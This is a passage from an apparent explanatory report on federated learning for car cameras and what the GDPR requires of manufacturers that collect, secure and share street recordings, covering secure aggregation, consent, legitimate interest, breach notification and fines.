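Robust averaging and gradient inversion both require the server to access each car's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In a common design, each pair of cars shares a secret random number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose that cars A, B and C have updates of +1, +1 and −50. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 12. The first car in each pair adds the number:

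| Car | Real update | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1 + 7 + 4 = 12 |
| B | +1 | 1 − 7 + 12 = 6 |
| C | −50 | −50 − 4 − 12 = −66 |
| Sum | −48 | −48 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the sum is correct. In practice they come from such a wide range that C's message would not stand out. The server can detect that a sum of −48 is suspicious, but the secret numbers that protect honest drivers' recordings also prevent it from identifying the car responsible. It cannot calculate a median either, because it has only the sum.

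Secure aggregation does not guarantee privacy either. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that it does not protect sufficiently against membership inference, so developers usually combine it with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues describe attacks in which a malicious server sends different models to different cars so that one car's contribution stands out in the total. Cars could guard against this by checking that they all received the same model.

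One compromise is to divide the cars into groups, hide the individual updates within each group and compare the group averages. If 100 cars are split into ten groups of ten, and one car reports −50 while the rest report +1, its group averages −4.1 and the other nine groups average +1, so the median of the groups is +1. But five such malicious cars in five different groups would lower that median to −1.55, whereas it would take 50 to shift the median of all 100 individual updates. Larger groups hide each driver better but also make attacks easier. In this example, the server also loses the updates from nine honest cars whenever it rejects a group because of one malicious car.

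Another approach is to limit what any car can contribute. If each car in the original example had to keep its report between −2 and +2, the attacker could lower the average only to (9 − 2) / 10 = 0.7. The server cannot see whether a report is within this range, so each car would have to prove it cryptographically, which takes extra computing. The limit would not stop a backdoor that stays within it.

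The server could also inspect updates without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers that calculate a result together, and homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (2025) cites two schemes, ShieldFL and FLOD, that aim to resist poisoning while keeping updates private. Yuca and colleagues describe drawbacks of both methods. Multi-party computation may require many participants to be online at once, which is a problem for parked cars. Homomorphic encryption takes a lot of computing, can make files several times larger, and may need a trusted organisation to issue the keys. If encryption made the 273-megabyte update four times as large, each car would send over a gigabyte per round.

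Encrypting only the most revealing part of an update would take less computation. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026) combines selective encryption with added noise in a driver-monitoring system. This combination reduces the privacy risk, but the noise can make small malicious changes harder to distinguish from legitimate ones.

### Why the GDPR still applies

European regulators prefer data to stay in the vehicle where possible, and federated learning fits that preference. The GDPR still applies to the manufacturer, however. *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning* (Truong, Sun and colleagues, 2020) concludes that such systems do not comply automatically, because someone may be able to extract personal information from the model updates.

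An update can be personal data even though it is a list of numbers, because the server normally knows which car sent it and the manufacturer often knows who owns the car. Removing the car's name may not be enough. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), which deals with motion-sensor data, warns that a server can match incoming updates to individual vehicles. Whether an update also reveals a passer-by depends on how well gradient inversion works against that network. The case for treating the data as anonymous is stronger if the server receives only a noisy sum of updates from thousands of cars, but the server is then also least able to find a poisoned update.

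The recordings are still personal data while they are in the car. Filming a pedestrian and training on the recording are both processing, wherever they happen. A manufacturer that decides which scenes the car keeps and what the network learns from them is probably a controller for that processing, even if it never receives any images.

Averaging does not make the finished model anonymous either. If the network has memorised a face from one car's recordings, the server sends that memorised data to every car as part of the model in the next round. The EDPB's test for trained models therefore applies to federated models as well as centrally trained ones.

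## What the GDPR requires of central collection

Tesla and BMW upload recordings to their own servers, so the GDPR's rules on collection apply in full. To see how those rules work, suppose that the clip of the child stepping out from behind a parked van also shows a woman on the pavement and the van's number plate, and that the file records the time, the place and the car's speed.

### Whether the clip is personal data

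An unblurred face or a readable number plate normally makes a recording personal data, because someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. It is less clear whether the recording is still personal data once the manufacturer has blurred the faces and replaced the owner's name with a code. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice help with such cases.

In Case C-319/22, decided in November 2023, a German association of parts dealers wanted the lorry maker Scania to supply machine-readable repair information, searchable by vehicle identification number (VIN). The Court ruled that a VIN becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person, though it is not personal data in itself. Registration certificates show the VIN next to the holder's name, so a garage may well be able to make that link. If so, the VIN is also indirectly personal data for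 the manufacturer that supplies it, even if the manufacturer could not make the link itself.

CNIL's *Utilisation des données de localisation des véhicules connectés* (2026), a recommendation the French data protection authority published on 30 June, applies the same reasoning to location. A car's position is personal data if someone can connect the car to its owner through the VIN, the registration or the insurance, or to a customer through a rental contract. If a rental car breaks down between two rentals, its position relates to nobody, so the GDPR does not apply.

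Case C-413/23 P, decided in September 2025, dealt with pseudonymised data. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court ruled that such data remain personal for the agency, which can reverse the codes, but may not be personal for a company that has no reasonable way of doing so. The agency still had to tell people about the recipient, because that duty depends on whether the agency can identify them when it collects the data.

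Suppose the manufacturer blurs the clip, gives it a random code and sends it to a labelling firm. The clip remains personal data for the manufacturer if the manufacturer can trace the code to a car. The labelling firm may hold no personal data, but only if the rest of the picture doesn't identify anyone. If the woman is unlocking a door with a visible house number, the firm could probably find out who lives there. In either case, the manufacturer has to mention such recipients in its privacy notice.

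A BMW clip is therefore personal data at least until the company's servers delete the VIN, and afterwards too if the remaining details can identify someone.

### Controllers, processors and private owners

The manufacturer is the controller of the uploaded clip because it decided which events to record and what to do with the recordings. In less obvious cases, CNIL suggests asking who decided to start the processing, who set its purpose, and who chose the data, the storage period and the security measures. Even if a contract calls a company a "processor", an authority can classify it differently. BMW and Qualcomm, which record video in jointly operated test cars, may be joint controllers. If so, they would have to agree on which of them informs people and answers their requests.

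The labelling firm is a processor as long as it follows the manufacturer's instructions, but it may want to keep the clip to train its own labelling network. CNIL accepts such reuse only if it is compatible with the original purpose and the controller has authorised it in writing. In CNIL's example, a company that supplies tracking boxes to a rental firm could use anonymised data to make the boxes more accurate, but it would normally need the drivers' consent to build a new service from identifiable journeys. A labelling firm that trained a general product on unblurred street video would be closer to the second case.

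Private individuals are exempt from the GDPR when they process data for purely personal or household purposes. In December 2014, the Court of Justice interpreted this exemption narrowly in Case C-212/13. A Czech homeowner, František Ryneš, had put a camera under his roof after someone repeatedly broke his windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The Court ruled that the exemption did not cover the camera because it filmed a public space, although it recognised that protecting his family and property could be a legitimate interest.

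Car cameras film public space almost exclusively. In Austria, a Tesla owner received a €600 fine for filming with the car's cameras. Owners who record the street for their own purposes may therefore be controllers themselves and have to justify the recording.

A manufacturer cannot rely on the household exemption for its own processing. According to CNIL, a manufacturer that supplies the means of processing must normally comply with the GDPR even if the data never leave the car. The only exception is when the driver starts the processing, controls it and alone benefits from it, and the manufacturer cannot access the data afterwards. A dashcam that saves to the owner's memory card might qualify, but fleet learning doesn't because the manufacturer chooses the clips and uses them for its own product.

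### Consent to read data from the car

The manufacturer also needs permission to take the clip out of the car. Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on electronic communications, a company must usually get the user's consent before it reads information stored on a connected device. A connected car is such a device, just like a phone or a computer, as the EDPB confirms in *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), its June summary of its guidelines on connected vehicles. The rule covers all stored information, including technical readings that are not personal data.

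The directive has two exceptions, which let a company act without consent to transmit a communication or to do what is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. If the driver asks for directions, the navigation service can read the car's position without consent. Training future driving software is not part of any service the driver asked for, so the second exception is unlikely to cover fleet learning. CNIL similarly requires a rental company to get customers' consent if it wants their location data to improve its service.

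The sale contract cannot replace consent. A company that relies on a contract must show that it could not provide the main thing it promised without the data. CNIL rejects the sale contract as a justification even for theft tracking, unless the customer has signed up for tracking, because a dealer can deliver a car without it. The same reasoning applies to training, since a dealer can deliver a car without using its recordings to train a model.

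Consent has to be a real choice. CNIL requires a positive action, such as ticking an empty box, separate from the general terms of sale. Refusing consent, or withdrawing it later, must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB adds that manufacturers cannot make consent a condition of buying or leasing the car, so an owner who refuses must still be able to drive it.

The driver may not be the person who consented to the data collection. If a woman's husband borrows her car and brakes for the child, the clip records his driving. CNIL recommends optional user profiles, so that each driver can make their own choices, and a mode that switches off all optional connected services. It doesn't require manufacturers to identify every driver, since compulsory logins would make the car less private.

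A manufacturer probably does not need anyone else's consent to read the data stored in its own test cars, because it is also the cars' user. But neither owning a test car nor having a customer's consent gives the manufacturer permission to process data about passers-by.

### Legitimate interest and the people on the pavement

A manufacturer cannot ask everyone on a street for consent before a car drives past. It therefore needs another of the GDPR's six legal bases, and the usual candidate is legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). This has three conditions:

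1. The company, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in the processing.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

Making a car better at detecting children should meet the first condition. The interest must also be real. CNIL's counterexample is a rental company that records every journey in case a customer later wants to contest a traffic fine. The company has no real interest of its own in such disputes, and the recordings would help only if a customer committed certain kinds of offence. A manufacturer that stored all its street video in case it became useful would face a similar objection.

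Necessity is harder to show because manufacturers have alternatives, including test cars and simulation. Their strongest argument for using customers' cars is that dangerous events are rare. A hundred test cars, each driving 200 km a day, would need more than three years to cover the 24 million kilometres that Dutch customers' Teslas drove in about two months. This supports uploading unusual scenes from customers' cars, but not thousands of clips of ordinary traffic that a test fleet could record in a week. It also does not justify leaving faces readable, since blurring them made almost no difference to pedestrian detection in the tests described earlier.

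Whether the manufacturer meets the third condition depends on the details. The woman on the pavement may expect a passing car to detect her and perhaps brake. She is less likely to expect a company to keep a video of her for years and show it to a contractor in another country. The GDPR also gives particular weight to children's interests, so the child's appearance in the clip counts against the manufacturer even though the software is meant to protect children. The manufacturer has a much stronger case if it keeps only a few blurred seconds and deletes them after use than if it keeps a searchable archive.

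Companies disagree about when they can rely on legitimate interest to film from vehicles. CNIL's *Compte rendu du premier atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* records their views from a discussion in April 2025. Some public transport operators doubted that they could rely on legitimate interest because the filming might be disproportionate, and one wanted a specific regulation. Private transport companies thought the GDPR's existing safeguards were enough. The discussion mainly concerned evidence after accidents and passenger safety, rather than AI training, but a carmaker has to weigh the same rights of people on the street.

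In its location recommendation, CNIL says that when a company needs consent to read data from a car, consent is usually the best legal basis for processing those data too. The manufacturer can get consent from the owner for data about their journeys, but not from strangers who appear in the images, so it would have to rely on consent for the owner and legitimate interest for everyone else in the same file. The recommendation is about location and does not resolve this difficulty.

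Some clips contain information that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as signs of a person's health or religion. Article 9 bans the processing of such data unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices say that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically health data. A label that marks the person as a wheelchair user is more likely to count as health data. Cars need to recognise wheelchair users to protect them, and a strict reading of Article 9 would make it harder to collect the training examples this requires.

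### Purpose, quantity and storage time

The manufacturer must state its purpose before it collects the clip and cannot later use it for an incompatible purpose. At the April 2025 meeting, CNIL heard manufacturers describe using cameras to improve driver assistance, settle disputes after accidents, deter vandalism, and sell images to transport authorities or mapping companies. A manufacturer that collects a clip to improve pedestrian detection cannot automatically use it for the other purposes. If the owner consented to one specific purpose, CNIL requires fresh consent for a new one, unless a law permits the new use.

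Data minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires. A car driven for an hour a day records seven hours of footage a week, of which one 30-second clip is about 0.12%. Selecting clips in the car therefore avoids collecting nearly all of the footage. The manufacturer can reduce the remaining data by shortening the clip, blurring it before upload and recording the location less precisely.

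In its June 2026 summary, the EDPB tells companies to process data in the vehicle or on the driver's phone where possible. For insurance based on driving style, the insurer should receive only a final score, not the raw readings. To find a stolen car, a company can collect the car's location once the owner reports the theft, but cannot track it continuously beforehand. Training is harder to do this way because a score cannot replace the images a network learns from. A manufacturer could still run the network in the car and upload a clip only when the network makes a mistake.

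The summary is strictest about data that reveal traffic offences, such as crossing a white line, or a car's speed combined with its location. Companies may generally process these data only inside the vehicle, where the driver keeps full control of them. Many useful training clips contain this information. If the driver was doing 62 km/h in a 50 km/h zone when the child appeared, the file shows an offence, and a driver who swerved may have crossed a white line. Deleting the recorded speed doesn't help, since anyone can estimate it from how fast the buildings move past. The car's path can't be deleted either if the clip is used to train an end-to-end network, which needs the path as its label.

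Read literally, this would exclude some of the most valuable clips from central training. But the summary simplifies guidelines that are not binding law, so an authority might accept a clip that nobody could connect to a driver. The full guidelines also leave the filming of public places to national law, and they give much less detailed advice about pedestrians' data than about drivers'.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage period, but a company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires and must be able to justify the period. Under the EDPB's video guidelines, keeping ordinary security camera footage for more than 72 hours requires more justification. A training clip has a different purpose and may be needed for months, but the possibility of training another network one day is a weak reason to keep it indefinitely.

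A manufacturer that deletes the original clips could keep blurred copies and hashes to help trace poisoned data later. However, a hash cannot show what was in a deleted clip, and blurring might hide a trigger on someone's face or number plate.

### Telling people that a car is filming them

Article 13 requires companies that collect data directly from people to inform them at the time of collection. Article 14, which covers data obtained any other way, lets a company skip individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort, as long as it protects people by other means, such as publishing the information.

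In December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on body cameras that a Stockholm transport company had given its ticket inspectors (Case C-422/24). It held that Article 13 applies, rather than Article 14, because the camera collects the data directly from the person it films. The Court accepted notice in layers, with the most important information on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. The same reasoning should apply to a camera on a car, although manufacturers would benefit if Article 14 applied instead.

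An inspector can wear a visible sign and speak to the passenger. A car passes too quickly for that. If a person can read a sticker from five metres before it reaches them to five metres after, a car travelling at 50 km/h gives them

10 / 13.9 ≈ 0.7 seconds

That may be enough to recognise a camera symbol, but not to scan a code or read a company's name. The woman on the pavement could also be looking the other way, or walking behind the car, where she can't see a sticker on its door.

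At the April 2025 meeting, the companies agreed that their main difficulty was that cameras meant for other purposes also filmed people and number plates. They argued that the effect on people was small if the car processed images locally and recorded nothing. They therefore wanted CNIL to concentrate on recordings, especially those that leave the vehicle. Training clips are among these. One goods transporter films roads from its vehicles and sells the images to local authorities and mapping services. It blurs the images first but was unsure whether it met its duty to inform people, and was working on stickers with a QR code linking to its privacy policy.

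Members of an association representing road users are filmed by others, and also film others themselves because recordings can help victims of hit-and-run drivers, particularly motorcyclists and cyclists. The association therefore argued that people should be told when someone films them and should tell others when they film. It also wanted clear rules on what cameras may record, and warned about misuse of the images, especially when people post them online. According to the meeting notes, none of these views commits CNIL to a future position.

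Stickers suit test cars better than customers' cars, because a test fleet is small and the manufacturer can also publish where it will drive. If every car of a popular model recorded clips, passers-by would learn little more from a sticker than from recognising the model. A public web page could explain the programme, but it would help only people who already suspected that a passing car had filmed them.

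### Individual rights and the risk assessment

The woman can ask the manufacturer for a copy of the clip, ask it to delete the clip, or object to its use. The manufacturer normally has a month to respond, but it first has to find the clip, and it may not know her name or what she looks like. Searching all the stored footage with face recognition would be more intrusive than the original recording.

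Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a company to collect extra data just to identify someone. If a car manufacturer can show that it cannot identify a pedestrian in its footage, most of her rights do not apply unless she supplies information that makes it possible. She could give the street and the exact time, and perhaps a photograph of what she was wearing. But if the manufacturer has removed the coordinates and blurred her face to protect her from strangers, even these details may not be enough, which makes her rights harder to use.

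CNIL applies the same principle to drivers. A manufacturer may refuse a request from someone other than the owner if it cannot tell that this person drove the car, but it must respond if the driver had logged into a personal profile. Passers-by have no such profile, and most don't know which company to ask, so a small number of requests would be poor evidence that people don't mind being filmed.

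Before the programme starts, the manufacturer will usually have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 requires one for processing that is likely to create a high risk, and lists large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places as an example. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out how the company will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the supervisory authority before processing begins. The EDPB advises doing the assessment early in the design phase. Engineers can then still decide to blur images in the car or collect less data, which is much harder once millions of clips are in storage.

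### The Volkswagen test car

In 2019 Austrian police stopped a car near Salzburg for a traffic check and noticed unusual attachments, which were cameras recording the surrounding traffic. Volkswagen was using the car to test and train a driver-assistance system meant to prevent accidents. In July 2022 Lower Saxony's data protection authority fined the company €1.1 million for breaching four articles of the GDPR.

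| Article | What it requires | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Informing people when collecting their data | Magnetic signs with a camera symbol and the required information |
| 28 | A contract with any processor | An agreement with the company that carried out the drives |
| 30 | A record of processing activities | An explanation of the technical and organisational safeguards |
| 35 | An impact assessment before high-risk processing | The DPIA |

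The authority said the signs were missing by mistake. It considered each breach minor, and Volkswagen had corrected them all. The company cooperated and accepted the fine, which equalled its average revenue for a little over two minutes in 2021.

The authority did not object to the research drives themselves, because they served to make roads safer. This suggests that manufacturers can lawfully film public roads to develop driving software if they prepare properly. However, this is only one decision, and it concerned a test car. A programme that collects clips from hundreds of thousands of customers would film far more people, many of them repeatedly and near their homes, and would need its own assessment.

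### Sending clips outside the EU

A clip that leaves the EU should keep a comparable level of protection. The simplest way to ensure this is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough. Without one, companies usually sign standard contractual clauses, which the Commission writes. They must also check whether the other country's laws would prevent the recipient from following those clauses and, if necessary, add safeguards such as encryption, though encryption offers little protection when engineers abroad must decrypt the clip to view it.

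The EU's July 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that have certified that they comply with the principles of the Data Privacy Framework. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because US intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the current decision by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed. If the Court of Justice struck down this decision too, a manufacturer that relied entirely on it would quickly need another legal way to transfer data to the United States.

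China has no adequacy decision. In the leading case, the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data received equivalent protection when staff in China accessed them remotely. TikTok appealed. The authority treated remote access as a transfer even where the data stayed on servers elsewhere. A Chinese carmaker that stores European street video in Frankfurt but lets engineers in Shenzhen open it would therefore have to justify a transfer and assess the Chinese state's powers to demand data, which contractual clauses cannot override.

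The same rules apply to contractors. If a labelling firm gives the clip to workers in a country without an adequacy decision, the manufacturer needs a lawful basis for that transfer too. Cropping the images first removes this requirement if nothing left in them relates to a person.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed changing several of these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The most far-reaching change was to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, and it would not become personal merely because a later recipient could. The first part of this change resembles the Court's 2025 ruling on pseudonymised data, but the second conflicts with the 2023 ruling on VINs, under which data can be indirectly personal for the company that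 passes them on.

Under this proposal, a manufacturer that had removed every link between a blurred clip and a car could have argued that the GDPR no longer applied, even if it shared the clip with a partner that could identify the street and the resident. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

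The member states also rejected it. They agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the Council would keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, with technical and legal guidance from the EDPB. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Among other things, Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

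The Council was more receptive to the Commission's proposal on AI training. The text would confirm that a company can rely on legitimate interest to train AI with personal data, even if it doesn't pseudonymise the data. Rudl reports that Article 6 of the GDPR would remain the legal basis and that people could object. White adds that the Council's position would let companies use sensitive data for AI training under new safeguards. This could help a manufacturer that wants to label wheelchair users.

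The Vienna-based privacy group noyb, chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems, considers the AI provision a disaster. In *AI*, noyb argues that the text would automatically make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful, including the use of data that people handed over decades ago for other reasons. It dismisses the promised safeguards because they only refer to duties that already exist, such as the right to object under Article 21. It also argues that American companies would gain most, since they hold the most data.

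The effect on the street clip depends on whether the balancing test would still apply. The EDPB already accepts that legitimate interest can justify AI training in some cases, so a text that merely confirmed this would change little. If companies could instead assume that their interest prevails, the manufacturer would no longer have to show that its need for the clip outweighs the child's privacy. noyb reads the text this way, while Rudl's account suggests that the ordinary conditions of Article 6 would still apply. The courts might have to decide. A right to object helps passers-by less than customers, because passers-by can use it only if they know who filmed them.

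The owner's consent would probably still be needed. The Council wants to keep the ePrivacy rules on reading data from devices but add exceptions. The new exceptions White describes cover providing a service, measuring audiences and keeping the user's device secure. Training a manufacturer's driving software does not clearly fall under any of them.

The European Parliament has yet to agree its position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that its political groups were still far apart in early October. Members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone. noyb's *Ranking* scores the amendments by their effect on privacy and puts the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, at the bottom. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left have clearly positive scores. The scores reflect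 noyb's view of what counts as a loss of privacy, but they show how divided Parliament is.

Parliament was expected to settle its position in February 2027, but that now looks doubtful because a dispute within the EPP has led it to pause negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus*, published on 7 December by the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. Once Parliament has a position, it must still negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until that text takes effect, manufacturers must follow the current rules.

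## What the GDPR requires when data leak or are altered

A manufacturer that has lawfully collected a street clip must also keep it secure under two provisions of the GDPR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016). Article 5(1)(f) makes "integrity and confidentiality" one of the law's basic principles. Article 32 sets out what the controller and any processors, such as labelling firms, must do to keep the data secure.

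### What "appropriate" security means

Article 32 requires a company to choose security measures that match the risk, based on how likely an incident is, how badly it could harm people, current technology and cost. Its examples include encrypting or pseudonymising data, keeping systems confidential, intact and available, being able to restore data after an incident, and regularly testing whether the measures work.

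Encryption and ordinary access controls might be enough for a store of cropped traffic signs. Unblurred street video needs stronger protection because it shows faces and homes. Encryption alone would not stop an intruder who obtains an application's access keys, as the CCC did at Cariad. The manufacturer can limit the damage by dividing the store into sections with separate keys, as long as no single program holds all of them. If 100,000 clips are divided equally among 50 sections, one stolen key exposes 2,000 clips.

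Article 32 also covers unauthorised changes. When recordings show identifiable people, the GDPR's security duty therefore includes signed hashes and restrictions on who can overwrite a file, which help against poisoning, as well as a backup from before the tampering.

A leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. In Case C-340/21, decided in December 2023, hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people. The Court of Justice ruled that national courts must examine the security measures themselves, and that the controller must prove they were appropriate. A manufacturer therefore needs test reports and access logs from before the leak. It cannot avoid liability by blaming a criminal if its poor security let the criminal in.

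### The definition of a breach

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a type of "breach of security", so unlawful processing alone does not qualify, as Thomas Helbing explains in *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*. A manufacturer that films a street without a legal basis infringes the GDPR, but this is not a personal data breach if its systems are working as intended.

The security failure must lead to destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure or unauthorised access. An intruder therefore causes a breach by watching a clip without copying it, or by changing a clip that never leaves the server.

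The result can be "accidental or unlawful", so a breach does not require intent to harm. An engineer who deletes the only copy of a thousand clips because the system lacked proper safeguards may have caused a breach.

Finally, the incident must affect personal data that someone has "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed". This covers a clip during upload, in storage or on an annotator's screen. According to Freshfields' *What kind of data breaches are relevant under the GDPR*, a company that believes an incident falls outside the definition must be able to prove it.

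### When poisoning is a breach

An annotator might deliberately delete the box around the child in an unblurred clip and mark the frame "empty road". The video is personal data, but the label's status is less clear. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-434/16 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A box that records where an identifiable child was standing probably relates to that child through its content. Deleting it without permission would then alter personal data and violate Article 32(4), which allows staff to process personal data only on the controller's instructions.

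A manufacturer could reply that the label is there to train a network and that nobody uses it to learn about the child. That argument is weaker if the attacker edits the video, for example by inserting a rider dressed in yellow into a real street scene, as in the attack on world models. An annotator's honest mistake makes the data inaccurate, which Article 5(1)(d) covers, but it isn't a breach unless security has failed.

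Even if deleting the box is a breach, the manufacturer may not have to report it. Article 33, reproduced in Deceptive Design's *GDPR Article 33*, exempts breaches that are unlikely to put "the rights and freedoms of natural persons" at risk. The missing box does little harm to the child in the clip, but it could contribute to the death of another child in front of a car that runs the poisoned network.

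A regulator could count that danger, because the article refers to natural persons in general. However, the harms that the GDPR associates with breaches, which Thomas Helbing lists, mostly affect the people the data describe. They include identity theft, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's data. Since the GDPR can be read either way, a manufacturer would be safer reporting the incident.

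If an attacker poisons the training data with computer-generated streets and invented pedestrians, the poisoning is not a personal data breach because it changes no personal data. The intrusion may still be a breach if the attacker could open real clips in the same store. The poisoning itself could be a breach if a synthetic scene was built from a real recording and someone in it remains recognisable.

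A supplier could also deliver a pretrained model with a backdoor without altering the manufacturer's recordings. This is normally not a personal data breach, even if the model is dangerous. The weights could count as personal data if the model has memorised information about people in its training data and therefore fails the EDPB's test for anonymity. Even then, it would be a breach only if the attacker altered, destroyed or exposed that information, and a backdoor that makes a car ignore stop signs need not do so.

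The GDPR does not regulate road safety as such. Article 1, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), limits the regulation to protecting people when others process their personal data, and to the free movement of those data. Installing a backdoor in every car of a fleet might therefore not be a breach, although losing a hard disk with 50 clear faces on it would be. Vehicle approval and cybersecurity rules cover the backdoor instead. A pedestrian injured by such a car would normally rely on product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

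### The first 72 hours of a leak

A hypothetical manufacturer with an annual turnover of €50 billion stores one clip from each of 100,000 customers' cars. The clips are unblurred and include coordinates. On Monday at 09:00, a security engineer confirms that an outsider has downloaded all of them.

The manufacturer must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, which gives it until Thursday at 09:00. Weekends count, so if the engineer had confirmed the leak on a Friday morning, the deadline would have been Monday morning. A late notice must explain the delay.

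The 72 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the breach. Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, this means being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A strange entry in an access log may justify a short investigation before the 72 hours start, but the manufacturer cannot delay the deadline by refusing to investigate. With poisoning, the manufacturer may become aware of the breach a year after the attacker altered the files.

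The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affects, the likely consequences, and what the manufacturer is doing about them, and it must give a contact. Article 33 lets the manufacturer supply this information in stages, so it does not need all of it by the deadline. It could report 100,000 stolen clips first and add the number of recognisable passers-by later. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

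A manufacturer with its main European office in one member state normally deals with that state's authority. Under the EDPB's guidelines, however, a company with no establishment in the EU has to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. An American or Chinese carmaker in that position might have to send more than 20 notices within 72 hours.

A labelling firm may discover the leak first. As a processor, it must tell the manufacturer without undue delay, but the GDPR gives no number of hours. Suppose that the firm discovers the leak on Friday at 17:00 and tells the manufacturer on Monday at 09:00. It has waited 64 hours. The EDPB considers the manufacturer aware only once the processor has informed it, so the authority might hear nothing for

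64 + 72 = 136 hours

This is more than five and a half days. The firm has probably broken its own duty by waiting all weekend, and a contract that requires notice within 24 hours would make this easier to prove.

### Telling the people in the clips

Article 34 requires the manufacturer to tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them, but it sets no 72-hour limit. Unblurred clips with coordinates almost certainly meet that threshold, since they could show a stalker where someone lives or a burglar when a house is empty. The manufacturer should therefore contact its customers as soon as it knows enough to give useful advice, which may be before Thursday.

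It would not have to do so if the outsider had obtained only encrypted clips and no keys. It could also rely on later measures that remove the high risk, such as recovering the only copy before anyone opened it, but this is hard to prove for files downloaded over the internet.

The manufacturer has its customers' email addresses, but not those of the passers-by. If each clip shows two recognisable strangers, the leak affects up to 200,000 people whom the manufacturer cannot name. It could trace some cars through their number plates, but it would have to collect the names of people it cannot yet identify.

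If notifying each person would take disproportionate effort, Article 34(3)(c), reproduced in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*, requires the company to inform people through a public communication or similar measure that is "equally effective". A page on the manufacturer's website would hardly meet that standard, because most passers-by have no reason to visit it. Announcements in national and local news would reach more of them. If many clips came from the same few streets, the manufacturer could also send letters to every address there.

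The announcement should give the places and dates of the recordings, so people can work out whether they might appear in one. A tool that let anyone enter a number plate would be riskier, because a jealous partner could use it to find out where someone had been. If the manufacturer has failed to inform people, the authority can order it to do so.

### Which fine applies

Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines, based on the whole corporate group's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For the manufacturer in the example, they are:

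| Ceiling | Maximum fine | Main duties covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €1 billion | Security (Article 32), breach notices (33 and 34), processor contracts (28), impact assessments (35) |
| 4% | €2 billion | Basic principles (5), legal basis (6), sensitive data (9), people's rights (12 to 22), transfers outside the EU (44 to 49) |

The law also sets fixed maximums of €10 million and €20 million, which apply when they are higher than the percentage of turnover. A labelling firm with a turnover of €30 million could therefore be fined up to €10 million for poor security, which is a third of its turnover, although 2% would be only €600,000.

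Poor security can fall under both rows, because Article 32 sets out the duty in detail and Article 5(1)(f) makes it a basic principle. Regulators have cited both articles for the same failure, even though the lower maximum fine for security failures would have little purpose if every failure under Article 32 also counted under Article 5. Britain's regulator cited both in 2020, when the GDPR still applied there, in fining British Airways £20 million over a theft of customer data. The manufacturer therefore cannot assume that its maximum fine is €1 billion. If one set of linked operations breaks several rules, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious infringement.

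Fines are usually far below the ceilings. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. In December 2024 the Irish authority fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 Facebook breach that affected about 29 million accounts. Of this, €11 million was for an incomplete notice and poor records of the breach, and €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the system.

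An authority can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, as the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (Case C-807/21). But the authority does not have to show that senior managers knew about the infringement.

### Compensation for fear and loss of control

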